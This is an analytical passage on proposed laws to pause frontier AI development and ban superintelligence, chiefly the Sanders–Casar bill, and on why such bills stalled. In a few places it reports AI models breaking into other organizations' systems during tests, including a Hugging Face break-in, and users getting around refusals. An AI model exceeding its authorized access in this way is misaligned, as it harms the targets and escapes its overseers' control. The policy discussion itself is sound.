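The threshold for the pause is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley's and Romney's bills. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10^25, but it lets developers keep training general-purpose models that pass the threshold. They normally have to test those models for serious risks and report serious incidents.

Developers of the newest models rarely disclose how they trained them, but some have published enough for an estimate by the usual rule of thumb. Meta disclosed that its largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and that it used about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

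6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

or nearly four times the threshold. Some other models, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, use only part of their network for each token, and only the parameters in use count in the estimate.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | At or above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | No |
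| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Heron (hypothetical) | 700 billion | 40 trillion | 1.7 × 10^26 | Yes |

OpenAI never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The pause would therefore begin slightly below GPT-4's level, which the 2023 open letter set as its limit. By 2026, all the leading American laboratories had almost certainly trained models above the threshold, and probably many times above it.

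DeepSeek-V3 was one of the strongest openly available models when it came out, but training it took only about a third of the operations that would bring it under the pause. The estimates also leave out most of the training that developers do after a model's initial training on text, such as practice on programming and mathematics problems. This later training has grown quickly and could push a model of V3's size over the threshold.

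A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at the chip speed and rental price assumed in earlier sections. A well-funded start-up could afford that, so the pause would affect more companies than it would with a 10^26 threshold. It would still affect almost no universities or small businesses.

### What a company could do during the pause

The pause concerns development, so it would not by itself stop a company from selling its existing models. The company could also keep building data centers unless Congress passed Sanders's separate moratorium on them.

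A company could also train new models below the threshold. Training a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the limit. MIRI's treaty drafters describe the number of operations needed for a given capability as falling threefold a year. Training Heron takes about 17 times the threshold, so if that rate continues, a company could legally train an equally capable model after about two years and seven months (3^2.6 ≈ 17).

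The precursor ban would partly close this gap because it depends on what a system can do. A small model that was good at breaking into computers would be illegal however little computing its training took. The compute threshold gradually becomes outdated, but the precursor ban has a weakness too, because nobody can reliably test for dangerous traits until the model exists.

If today's frontier models already have a listed trait, though, the pause adds much less than its prominence suggests, because a company gains little from permission to keep selling its best model if it cannot legally possess that model. The pause would then matter mainly for large models with none of the traits, such as a very large translation system.

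The pause could also block repairs to existing models. Suppose Heron's developer finds that a certain phrasing makes Heron give dangerous medical advice, and wants to train it a little more to stop this. Heron took more than 10^25 operations to train, so the extra training could count as developing a system covered by the pause. The sponsors presumably don't want to forbid such repairs, since the department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which usually requires more training too. An express exemption for safety fixes would avoid the conflict, but it would give companies a reason to describe every upgrade as a fix.

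### Waiting for a department

Congress would leave the length of the pause to the executive branch, and nobody can predict how long it would be. The pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, was "up and running" and had established rules and a process for reviewing models.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a useful comparison because Congress also created it to regulate a powerful industry. In July 2010, President Obama signed the law that created the bureau. It opened a year later and issued its main rule on whether borrowers can afford their mortgages in January 2013, two and a half years after the law. For part of that time it had no director because Republican senators refused to confirm one. A department with a harder technical subject could easily take as long.

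A pause of two and a half years would worsen the overhang that critics of the 2023 letter warned about. In the example from the section on that letter, chips and algorithms together multiply effective compute by 12 every year. At that rate, the first unrestricted training run could use about 500 times (12^2.5) as much effective compute as the last permitted one. With the slower growth that seems more likely during a pause, it would use about 16 times as much. The department could prevent most of this increase by raising the permitted size in steps, so what its first rules said would matter more than when it issued them.

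The pause could also be very short. A President who opposed it could nominate a secretary who shared that view, issue a few pages of permissive rules, and declare the department ready. This would take more than a few weeks, because federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments, and opponents could sue over plainly inadequate rules. A President who favored a halt could prolong the pause by leaving the department unstaffed for years. Although the sponsors wanted experts to decide when development could resume, the bill gives much of that decision to whoever appoints them.

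One argument for tying the pause to the department is that it would make AI companies want the department to succeed. Industries usually lobby to delay or underfund a new regulator. Here, every month of delay would keep the companies' largest projects on hold, so they would have a reason to press the Senate to confirm the department's leaders and fund it, though they would also press for lenient rules.

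### Approval, charters and penalties

Once the pause ended, a company would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, as in the licensing idea that senators discussed in 2023. This would raise the same difficulties as the Center for AI Policy's model bill, especially what evidence would convince an examiner that a frontier model was safe. Unlike that bill, Sanders and Casar's bill would provide no way for the most capable systems to be approved.

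A company that violated or tried to evade the bans or the pause would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Most American companies are chartered by a state, often Delaware, which makes it awkward for the federal government to dissolve them. The bill provides for federally chartered AI companies, whose charters the federal government could revoke more easily.

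Dissolving a company is a far harsher penalty than the fines in the kill switch and audit bills, and it may be too harsh to use. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. Federal prosecutors became more reluctant to charge large companies, and often settled for fines and promises instead. Officials would be at least as reluctant to dissolve a company whose models hospitals and banks used every day. A schedule of large fines, with dissolution for the worst cases, would be a more credible threat.

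Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors' summaries refer only to "persons", so the penalty could apply to engineers who train a banned system and investors who fund the work, as well as to chief executives.

The sponsors say this penalty is similar to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One federal law does set the same 20-year maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power with a nuclear weapons program, but it applies to people who willfully take part or knowingly provide support. As Schlangen points out, the Sanders and Casar bill also covers people who were only reckless.

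### What counts as reckless

Recklessness in American criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which is worse than carelessness. If evaluators told the head of training that Heron's successor would probably be able to automate AI research, and she continued without taking any precaution, a jury could easily find her reckless. If the ability appeared without warning after sensible tests, she would have a good defense.

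Most real cases would fall between these two. Everyone at a frontier laboratory knows that the next model will probably be better at AI research than the last one, since that is part of their goal. They are all aware of the risk, so their defense would depend on whether a jury thought taking it was justified. Supporters of the bill would say that someone who knowingly risks creating an uncontrollable system deserves prison as much as someone who creates one on purpose. That argument is persuasive for superintelligence itself, but less so for possessing a model with one of six traits, most of which could appear in systems that never come close to superintelligence.

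A recklessness standard can also discourage testing, because evaluators' warnings become evidence of what managers knew. A company that deliberately avoided finding out would also take a legal risk, because courts often treat such ignorance as knowledge. A safe harbor would better protect anyone who tests a model, promptly reports a listed trait and stops using the model. The department could supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities much more effectively if companies could report them without admitting to a crime.

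### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

Schlangen's main objection is that the ban would cover existing AI models. He cites the release the sponsors issued when they introduced the bill, which says that AI models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits. If the release is accurate, anyone who possesses one of those models would break the law as soon as the ban took effect.

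Schlangen's argument is weaker for research than for hacking. The bill refers to the capacity to automate "the process" of AI research and development. Schlangen reads this to include a model that automates any part of the process, and he notes that "greatly" qualifies only "accelerate". A court could decide that a model must be able to do the whole process, from choosing a question to judging the results. Under this narrower reading, a model that writes most of a laboratory's code but needs people to direct it would be legal unless it "greatly" accelerated the work. American judges usually resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor, and they give little weight to press releases when they interpret a statute.

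The hacking trait is much harder to dispute. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. The best-known case was the Hugging Face break-in. It would be hard to claim that those models could not get around restrictions and hack into computers. Any other model with similar programming skill probably has the trait too, whether or not it has ever hacked anything.

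Schlangen is probably right that the bill would make some of today's leading models illegal, though not mainly for the reason he gives first. The sponsors might not regard this as a mistake. When the bill was introduced, Casar said it would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of people. A law that immediately halts a capability has to affect systems that already have it. The title of Schlangen's article says the bill punishes today's AI for what tomorrow's might do, but many safety laws, such as those requiring licenses for nuclear reactors, forbid a dangerous activity before it has hurt anyone.

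It is unclear whether a company could comply without destroying its model. Developers commonly train models to refuse requests for help with hacking, but the models keep the ability, and users have repeatedly found ways around the refusals. Removing the ability may be impossible without making a model much worse at programming, because finding a flaw in software requires many of the same skills as fixing one. Most current models could stay on the market after some extra work if the department accepted refusals as compliance. If it insisted on removing the ability, the ban would take away, at enormous cost, the coding assistants that many companies now depend on.

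Security firms also need AI that can find weaknesses in computer networks before criminals do. Alex Sobel's British bill has the same problem. An exemption for licensed defensive work would help, though the systems that broke into Hugging Face and the other organizations were taking part in authorized tests.

Schlangen also complains that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill and is not defined. This matters less than it sounds, because the operative ban relies on the trait of automating or greatly accelerating AI research, which a court could apply without defining recursive self-improvement. That trait is also broader, since it covers a system that speeds up a laboratory's research even if no AI ever builds its own successor. The main uncertainty is the word "greatly", which could mean a tenth faster or ten times faster.

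### The sponsors' answers and the cost of delay

On the day he introduced the bill, Sanders told reporters he would rather be called an alarmist than be a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams. His remark explains why he would accept a law that stops too much, but not which of a company's models would be illegal. When an interviewer asked Casar how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, he pointed to the bill.

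Sanders's office makes a better argument by citing major AI developers' statements that they would halt or pause if their systems became difficult to operate safely or advanced faster than their safeguards. A law would hold all of them to that promise at once, so no company would lose ground to its American competitors by keeping it. But the companies meant to decide for themselves when those conditions were met, and Congress would be halting everyone above a compute threshold, whether or not their safeguards had fallen behind.

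The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the proposal as soon as its sponsors announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" and argued that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for American families (ITIF, 2026). He acknowledged that advanced AI raises real questions for policymakers.

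Castro's argument is much stronger against the pause and the precursor ban than against the ban on superintelligence. Many of AI's most useful scientific tools are specialized. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less than 10^25 operations to train, and a similar tool could be developed during the pause if it had none of the six traits. But general models also help scientists, and delaying better ones by several years would hold back research. Some specialized biology tools could also fall under the ban on weapons-related abilities, because a system that designs a harmless virus to deliver a treatment may be able to design a harmful one.

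Supporters would reply that the benefits will still be available after a delay, while people cannot recover from losing control of AI. This is a good reason to accept some delay if the danger is substantial, but it does not justify forbidding more than the danger requires. The precursor ban would be easier to defend if the sponsors had limited it to systems trained above some modest amount of compute or exempted people who only use a model.

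### A duty to seek agreements abroad

The bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. This is the sponsors' response to the fear that China would overtake a country that stopped. The policy is less strict than the export ban in Sanders's data center bill.

Congress can declare such a policy, but it cannot make a President negotiate sincerely. The day before the bill was introduced, Trump told the UN that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Sobel's bill at least creates a duty that can be checked, by requiring a British minister to hold a meeting on the subject every six months.

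Casar cites Cold War agreements as precedents. Most limited weapons that both sides already had, such as long-range missiles, and each side could count the other's from satellites. The closest precedent for a complete ban is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which outlawed a whole class of weapons but had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Bitter rivals were able to agree, as Casar says, but the Soviet program also shows the risk of a ban without verification.

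### Who supports the bill

Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, so the bill has the backing of an organized part of the Democratic Party as well as that of Sanders, an independent. Sanders and Casar said the bill should be among the Democrats' top priorities if they won Congress in November. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on even milder rules.

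Several employees of the companies that the bill would restrict endorsed it in a statement. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path and called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future".

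These endorsements show that some people who understand the technology think a ban would be justified even though it would hurt their own employers. They are weak evidence of how common that view is inside the laboratories. Scholz supports a ban for "the foreseeable future", and Cerón Uribe believes superintelligence could turn out very well. Both positions fit a ban that would end when researchers could show control, as in the 2025 statement, better than the bill's permanent one.

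After the midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, took up both of the bill's main demands. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, she wrote that Congress's top priority must be to restrain the leading laboratories, "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027". Geoffrey Hinton had recently said that Congress had perhaps a year left to act. On the day Ansari wrote, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. He urged the industry to act very differently from its "default path" but did not ask for a ban, and a company could read his words as a call only for better safety work.

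### METR's assessment and Casar's "skinny bill"

By then Casar was considering a smaller bill. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

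METR's estimate implies a range for how much AI contributed. Call the earlier rate of improvement 1 and the new rate 2. If AI accounts for more than half of the increase, then without it the rate would have been somewhere between 1 and 1.5. AI therefore made progress faster by a factor of between

2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33 and 2 ÷ 1 = 2

or somewhere from a third faster to twice as fast. A doubling would probably count as "greatly" accelerating research under the Sanders and Casar bill, but a court could disagree about a third.

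These figures are not evidence that AI had begun to improve itself without people. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to check, and models tend to do better on these than on open-ended research. A simple model of automation also shows how far there might be to go. If AI instantly does a share s of the work and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

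1 ÷ (1 − s)

If work goes a third faster, AI has taken over a quarter of it, and if work goes twice as fast, AI has taken over half. At 90 percent, work would go 10 times as fast, and at 99 percent, 100 times. The last tasks that still need people therefore hold back most of the possible speedup. This is reassuring while those tasks remain hard to automate, but progress could accelerate very suddenly if AI learns to do them, which is a reason for alarm.

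In an interview with the podcast *Machine Gods* released on 11 November, Casar called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement "a really important priority" for the new Congress and said he thought it might attract Republicans. He said it would apply until people had better control of the situation, which would make it a conditional pause rather than a permanent ban.

A narrower bill aimed at recursive self-improvement could avoid several of the faults in S. 5493. It would need no new Cabinet department and would not have to criminalize possessing a model that can hack. It would also focus on the activity most likely to leave regulators no time to react. But it would have to define recursive self-improvement, which S. 5493 does not do, and each obvious definition has a problem.

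A law could require a human to approve every important step of AI research. To avoid the meaningless approvals that Sobel's bill would allow, the law would need to specify how much the reviewers must understand, and perhaps limit how many proposals one person may approve in a day.

Congress could instead define "greatly" with a numerical limit, such as twice the rate of improvement in the roughly 18 months before November 2025, and ask an organization like METR to measure it. But METR's result would arrive after the acceleration had happened, and it would depend on data controlled by the companies, which would have a strong reason to understate their progress. A rate of improvement can also double because a company hired better researchers or bought more chips, so the law would rely on METR's judgment about the cause, which is the least certain part of its assessment.

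A simpler rule would forbid AI systems from starting or directing large training runs unless a named engineer was legally responsible for the decision. Compliance would be much easier to check, because large runs leave records of who used the chips. But the rule would do little to stop an AI from inventing a better algorithm and giving it to that engineer, who would want to use it.

The narrower bill would also be harder to extend to other countries than a limit on training. Inspectors might notice a giant training run, but a data center where AI is improving its own algorithms looks much like one that is serving customers. The leading laboratories would probably fight a ban on recursive self-improvement at least as hard as a ban on superintelligence, because it would forbid work they were already doing in November 2026.

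## Which proposals reached a vote, and why

No federal bill to pause AI, license it or ban superintelligence appears to have received a vote, even in committee. The table places the main proposals on the eight-stage ladder from public statement to law, starting with those that got furthest.

| Proposal | Date | Highest stage reached | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, New York | Passed June 2025 | 8, signed | Replacement without the release bar takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
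| SB 1047, California | Passed August 2024 | 8, vetoed | Dead, no override attempt |
| LD 307, Maine data centers | Passed April 2026 | 8, vetoed | Override failed in the House |
| New York data center bill | Passed June 2026 | 7, passage | Waiting for the governor in late November |
| AJR 6, California | May 2023 | 3, introduced | Died in committee |
| Romney's bill (S. 5616) | December 2024 | 3, introduced | Lapsed January 2025 |
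| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (S. 2938) | September 2025 | 3, introduced | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Sanders's data center bill (S. 4214) | March 2026 | 3, introduced | Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | July 2026 | 3, introduced | House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | 3, introduced | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Sobel's bill, Britain | September 2026 | 3, introduced | Second reading due 13 November, outcome unclear |
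| British kill switch amendments | 2026 | 3, proposed | Unclear whether either house voted |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | September 2026 | 3, introduced | In committee, Sanders plans to revive it in January |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill | April 2024, revised 2025 | 2, model bill | No known sponsor |
| MIRI's draft treaty | November 2025 | 2, draft text | No government has proposed it |
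| Other treaty plans (PauseAI, Existential Risk Observatory, *A Narrow Path*) | 2023–2025 | 1, public proposal | No government has adopted one |
| Six-month pause letter | March 2023 | 1, statement | No laboratory paused in response |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework | September 2023 | 1, outline | The same senators introduced S. 2938 two years later |
| Red lines call | September 2025 | 1, statement | No agreed list |
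| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | 1, statement | Still collecting signatures at the end of 2025 |

Governor Hochul's data center moratorium, in force since July 2026, is missing from the table because she imposed it by executive order.

As far as is known, every bill in the table either stalled soon after its introduction or passed both chambers of its legislature, and none stopped between stages 4 and 6. The four that passed were all state bills, and none would have halted AI development in general. Two would have barred the release of unsafe models, and two would have stopped approvals for large data centers.

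As of 3 December 2026, no legislature is known to have held a floor vote on a general pause in AI development or a ban on superintelligence. This is close to certain for the U.S. Congress. After the midterm elections, The Standard reported that both versions of the Sanders and Casar ban were still in committee, the Senate version in Commerce and the House version in Oversight and Government Reform. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate floor speech on 2 December, but no measure was up for a vote.

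The claim is less certain for the rest of the world, since a small parliament or one chamber of an American state legislature could have voted on such a measure without much notice. Britain is a borderline case because, if anyone forced a vote on 8 September, MPs were deciding whether Alex Sobel could introduce his ban, not whether to enact it.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

Both chambers of Congress have voted on a bill containing an AI moratorium, but the moratorium would have halted regulation of AI rather than its development. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill 215 to 214, with one member voting present, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's floor summary, *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025). All 215 votes in favor came from Republicans, while two Republicans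 and 212 Democrats voted against. The summary lists the vote under 21 May because that day's session ran into the morning of the 22nd.

The vote is poor evidence of support for the moratorium, because the moratorium was a small part of a very large bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known it was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. The bill passed 215 to 214, so her no vote would have defeated it.

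In the Senate, the bill's sponsors used reconciliation, a budget procedure that prevents a filibuster but requires each provision to affect federal spending or revenue. The Senate version therefore would have enforced the moratorium only by barring states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Divided equally, that is $10 million a state, which California could easily have turned down.

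Even this milder version kept losing support, News From The States reported. A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Congress against it, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also asked senators to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, to shorten it to five years and exempt certain state laws, Inside Privacy reported. The deal collapsed within days. Blackburn then joined Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

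On 1 July 2025 the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 (record vote 363). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* and the official action log, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), both give this tally.

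The 99–1 tally exaggerates the opposition. Only Tillis voted no, so Cruz must have voted to remove a measure he had spent weeks defending. Once he had lost, he and his allies had little reason to go on record against their own governors. The vote also doesn't show that senators wanted to slow AI down, since Cantwell said she was protecting state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

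The result still mattered to people who want limits on frontier models, because the House's version would probably have stopped New York from enforcing the RAISE Act's bar on releasing unsafe models. New York's legislature had passed the act on 12 June, between the two votes in Congress.

### Later attempts at preemption

Republicans tried again within five months. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that new preemption language was circulating in Congress that November. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission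 voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules override some state AI laws.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a President nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law. It is probably right about the President, because only Congress can make a federal law. But a lawsuit can pressure a state before a judge rules. In May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, the state replaced that law with a milder one.

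The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from June 2026, would have preempted state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who has proposed his own AI safety bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

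The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) has a preemption section whose heading refers to state laws on "model development". If the section was as narrow as its heading, it would have blocked a state law modeled on SB 1047 but not a town's limit on a data center's electricity use.

Later proposals would preempt fewer state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states only from adding duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan's November outline would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. On 22 November, governors from both parties asked Congress to handle national and international risks and let states regulate how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Under that division,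 a pause in frontier training would be a federal matter.

### The ordinary odds against a bill

Most bills never get a vote, which is the simplest explanation for why these proposals didn't. Members of Congress introduce roughly 15,000 bills in a typical two-year term. Committees approve perhaps one in ten, and about 300, or 2 percent, become law.

AI bills do about as badly. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists 27 bills on civil liberties and consumer protection as of 3 August. One had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing sexual images without the subject's consent. Another had passed the Senate, and the other 25 had only been introduced. The tracker also lists Sanders's data center moratorium and its House counterpart, H.R. 9442, as introduced.

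Six federal proposals in the table were introduced as bills. If each had a one-in-ten chance of a committee vote, and the chances were independent, the probability that none would get a vote is

0.9^6 ≈ 0.53

So the failure of all six needs no special explanation. Five also had less time than a typical bill because their sponsors introduced them in the final year of a Congress or, in Romney's case, its final weeks.

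State bills are more likely to pass than federal ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast. That is nearly 12 percent, about six times the federal rate, which helps explain why all four bills that passed were state bills. These four don't show that state legislatures usually pass such bills, because national news outlets rarely cover a state bill until it passes, and at least 15 other states were considering limits on data centers in October 2026 but had not enacted one.

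The base rate also doesn't explain why the bills that passed were so much narrower than a pause.

### Who controls the agenda

Committee chairs can stop a bill by doing nothing. In the 119th Congress, the Senate sent the testing bill (S. 2938), the data center moratorium (S. 4214) and the superintelligence ban (S. 5493) to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, who had sought a ten-year halt to state AI regulation. He would probably have blocked the superintelligence ban even if it had been popular with his committee.

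This explanation fits the House less well. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, publicly endorsed a kill switch, but the AI Kill Switch Act went to the Homeland Security Committee. Its chair, Andrew Garbarino of New York, told MeriTalk (*Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*) that he wanted "practical measures" to protect federal systems and infrastructure, and stressed helping defenders use AI. He did not reject the bill, and four months is a short time for a committee to act.

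The fight over state laws shows the limits of a chair's power. Cruz lost despite having Republican majorities, a supportive President and a bill that had to pass. Party leaders could not prevent a vote on Blackburn's amendment because reconciliation ends with a "vote-a-rama", a session in which any senator can demand votes on amendments.

A senator who supports a pause could use the same procedure to offer an amendment. If another senator objected that it had little to do with the budget, it would need 60 votes and almost certainly fail, but every senator would have to take a position. No senator is known to have tried this. Sanders may prefer to build support first, because a lopsided defeat would make his bill look hopeless.

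### The White House and its accord

Trump's administration has opposed binding limits on AI development. The Standard reported that his Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing before new models are released, though it included measures against national security risks. After the elections he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his term for AI. According to the Associated Press, his resistance to oversight put him at odds with AI executives Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who were more willing to see AI regulated.

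Trump has preferred promises from AI companies to legislation. On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders introduced the ban on superintelligence, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies would set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and create a board committee. Tom's Hardware described the accord as a promise to "self-police" after reports of AI models attacking computers on the internet.

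The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Outside auditing is central to both the accord and the FRONTIER Act, but under the bill the government would license the auditors of the largest companies and could punish a company that refused them. The accord gives legislators who would rather not vote a reason to wait and see whether the promises work. But it can't explain why earlier bills stalled, because most had been in committee for months when the companies signed.

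White House opposition only partly explains why these proposals failed. Romney's bill, the 2024 model bill and California's AJR 6 all failed while Joe Biden was President, and no federal bill in the table has got far enough for Trump to veto. Trump's opposition probably discouraged Republicans from supporting a halt and congressional leaders from spending time on one. But the administration also wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it.

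Trump has also signed laws that restrict AI or the companies behind it, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Under a bill he signed on 3 December 2026, regulators will require new data centers to have plans to pay for any extra electricity demand or build their own power sources, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The bill also makes data centers easier to build by speeding up federal permits and limiting lawsuits. Both laws deal with unpopular side effects of AI, and neither limits what companies can train.

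### Lobbying and election money

AI companies and investors have spent large sums on politics, though not all on the same side. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

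Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), summarizing a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, mentions nearly half a billion dollars of spending in the 2026 elections. It is unclear from the wording whether Musk spent all of that or the total includes spending by pro-AI committees. Musk has many political interests besides AI, so the figure is a poor measure of what the industry spent to prevent regulation.

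The best-documented lobbying success in Congress was Nvidia's 2025 campaign, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defense bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Senator Jim Banks, the act's Republican sponsor, said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). A year later, after Nvidia's chief executive had briefly lost his job over a scandal, congressional leaders agreed to put three other measures against chip sales to China in the next defense bill.

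The lobbying explanation fits SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, where opponents needed to persuade only one governor. It also fits the GAIN AI Act, because a few leaders negotiate the final defense bill in private. The industry has done much worse in open votes. It lost the Senate vote on state AI laws and almost every local ballot measure on data centers. According to Newsroom America, the pro-AI committees and Musk got almost nothing for their spending in the midterms.

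Money seems to work best when few people decide and the public isn't watching, though it can fail even then. In May 2026, for example, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

Lobbying is a weak explanation for why the most restrictive bills did not reach a vote. Large technology companies had little reason to fight S. 4214, which had no Senate cosponsors in April 2026. If a ban on superintelligence came close to passing, they would surely spend far more on lobbying against it.

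### Costs that voters can see

The best explanation for the pattern in the table is that people can see data centers' effect on their electricity bills and hear the cooling fans, while experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Two legislatures and voters in many localities passed data center moratoria in 2026, mostly because of concerns about power, water and noise. The federal bills that got furthest dealt with harms that had already happened to identifiable people. By August 2026, the House had passed a children's online safety package that includes rules for chatbots, and the Senate had passed a bill that would let victims sue over sexually explicit deepfakes.

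The main exceptions are SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, which both passed easily even though they dealt with mass casualties and billion-dollar cyberattacks that no AI model had caused. Neither would have burdened most voters, because the duties applied to a few rich companies, which could keep training and selling models. A general pause would affect investors, employees, and everyone hoping for a better model. Legislators may therefore be willing to act on an uncertain danger when doing so burdens few people.

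A proposal that addresses a harm voters can see may still fail to become law. Governor Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium because it would have deprived one town of a $550 million project, a loss as local and visible as a higher electricity bill.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which made the danger from AI itself easier to see. Members of Congress responded with bills and letters but held no votes. In his December speech, Sanders listed more incidents, including disruptions in banking and air travel and the failure of a classified communications system at the National Security Agency, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Congress spent much of the autumn campaigning, so the lack of votes since July is not strong evidence that such incidents make no difference. What Congress does in early 2027 will be better evidence.

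### What the midterms changed

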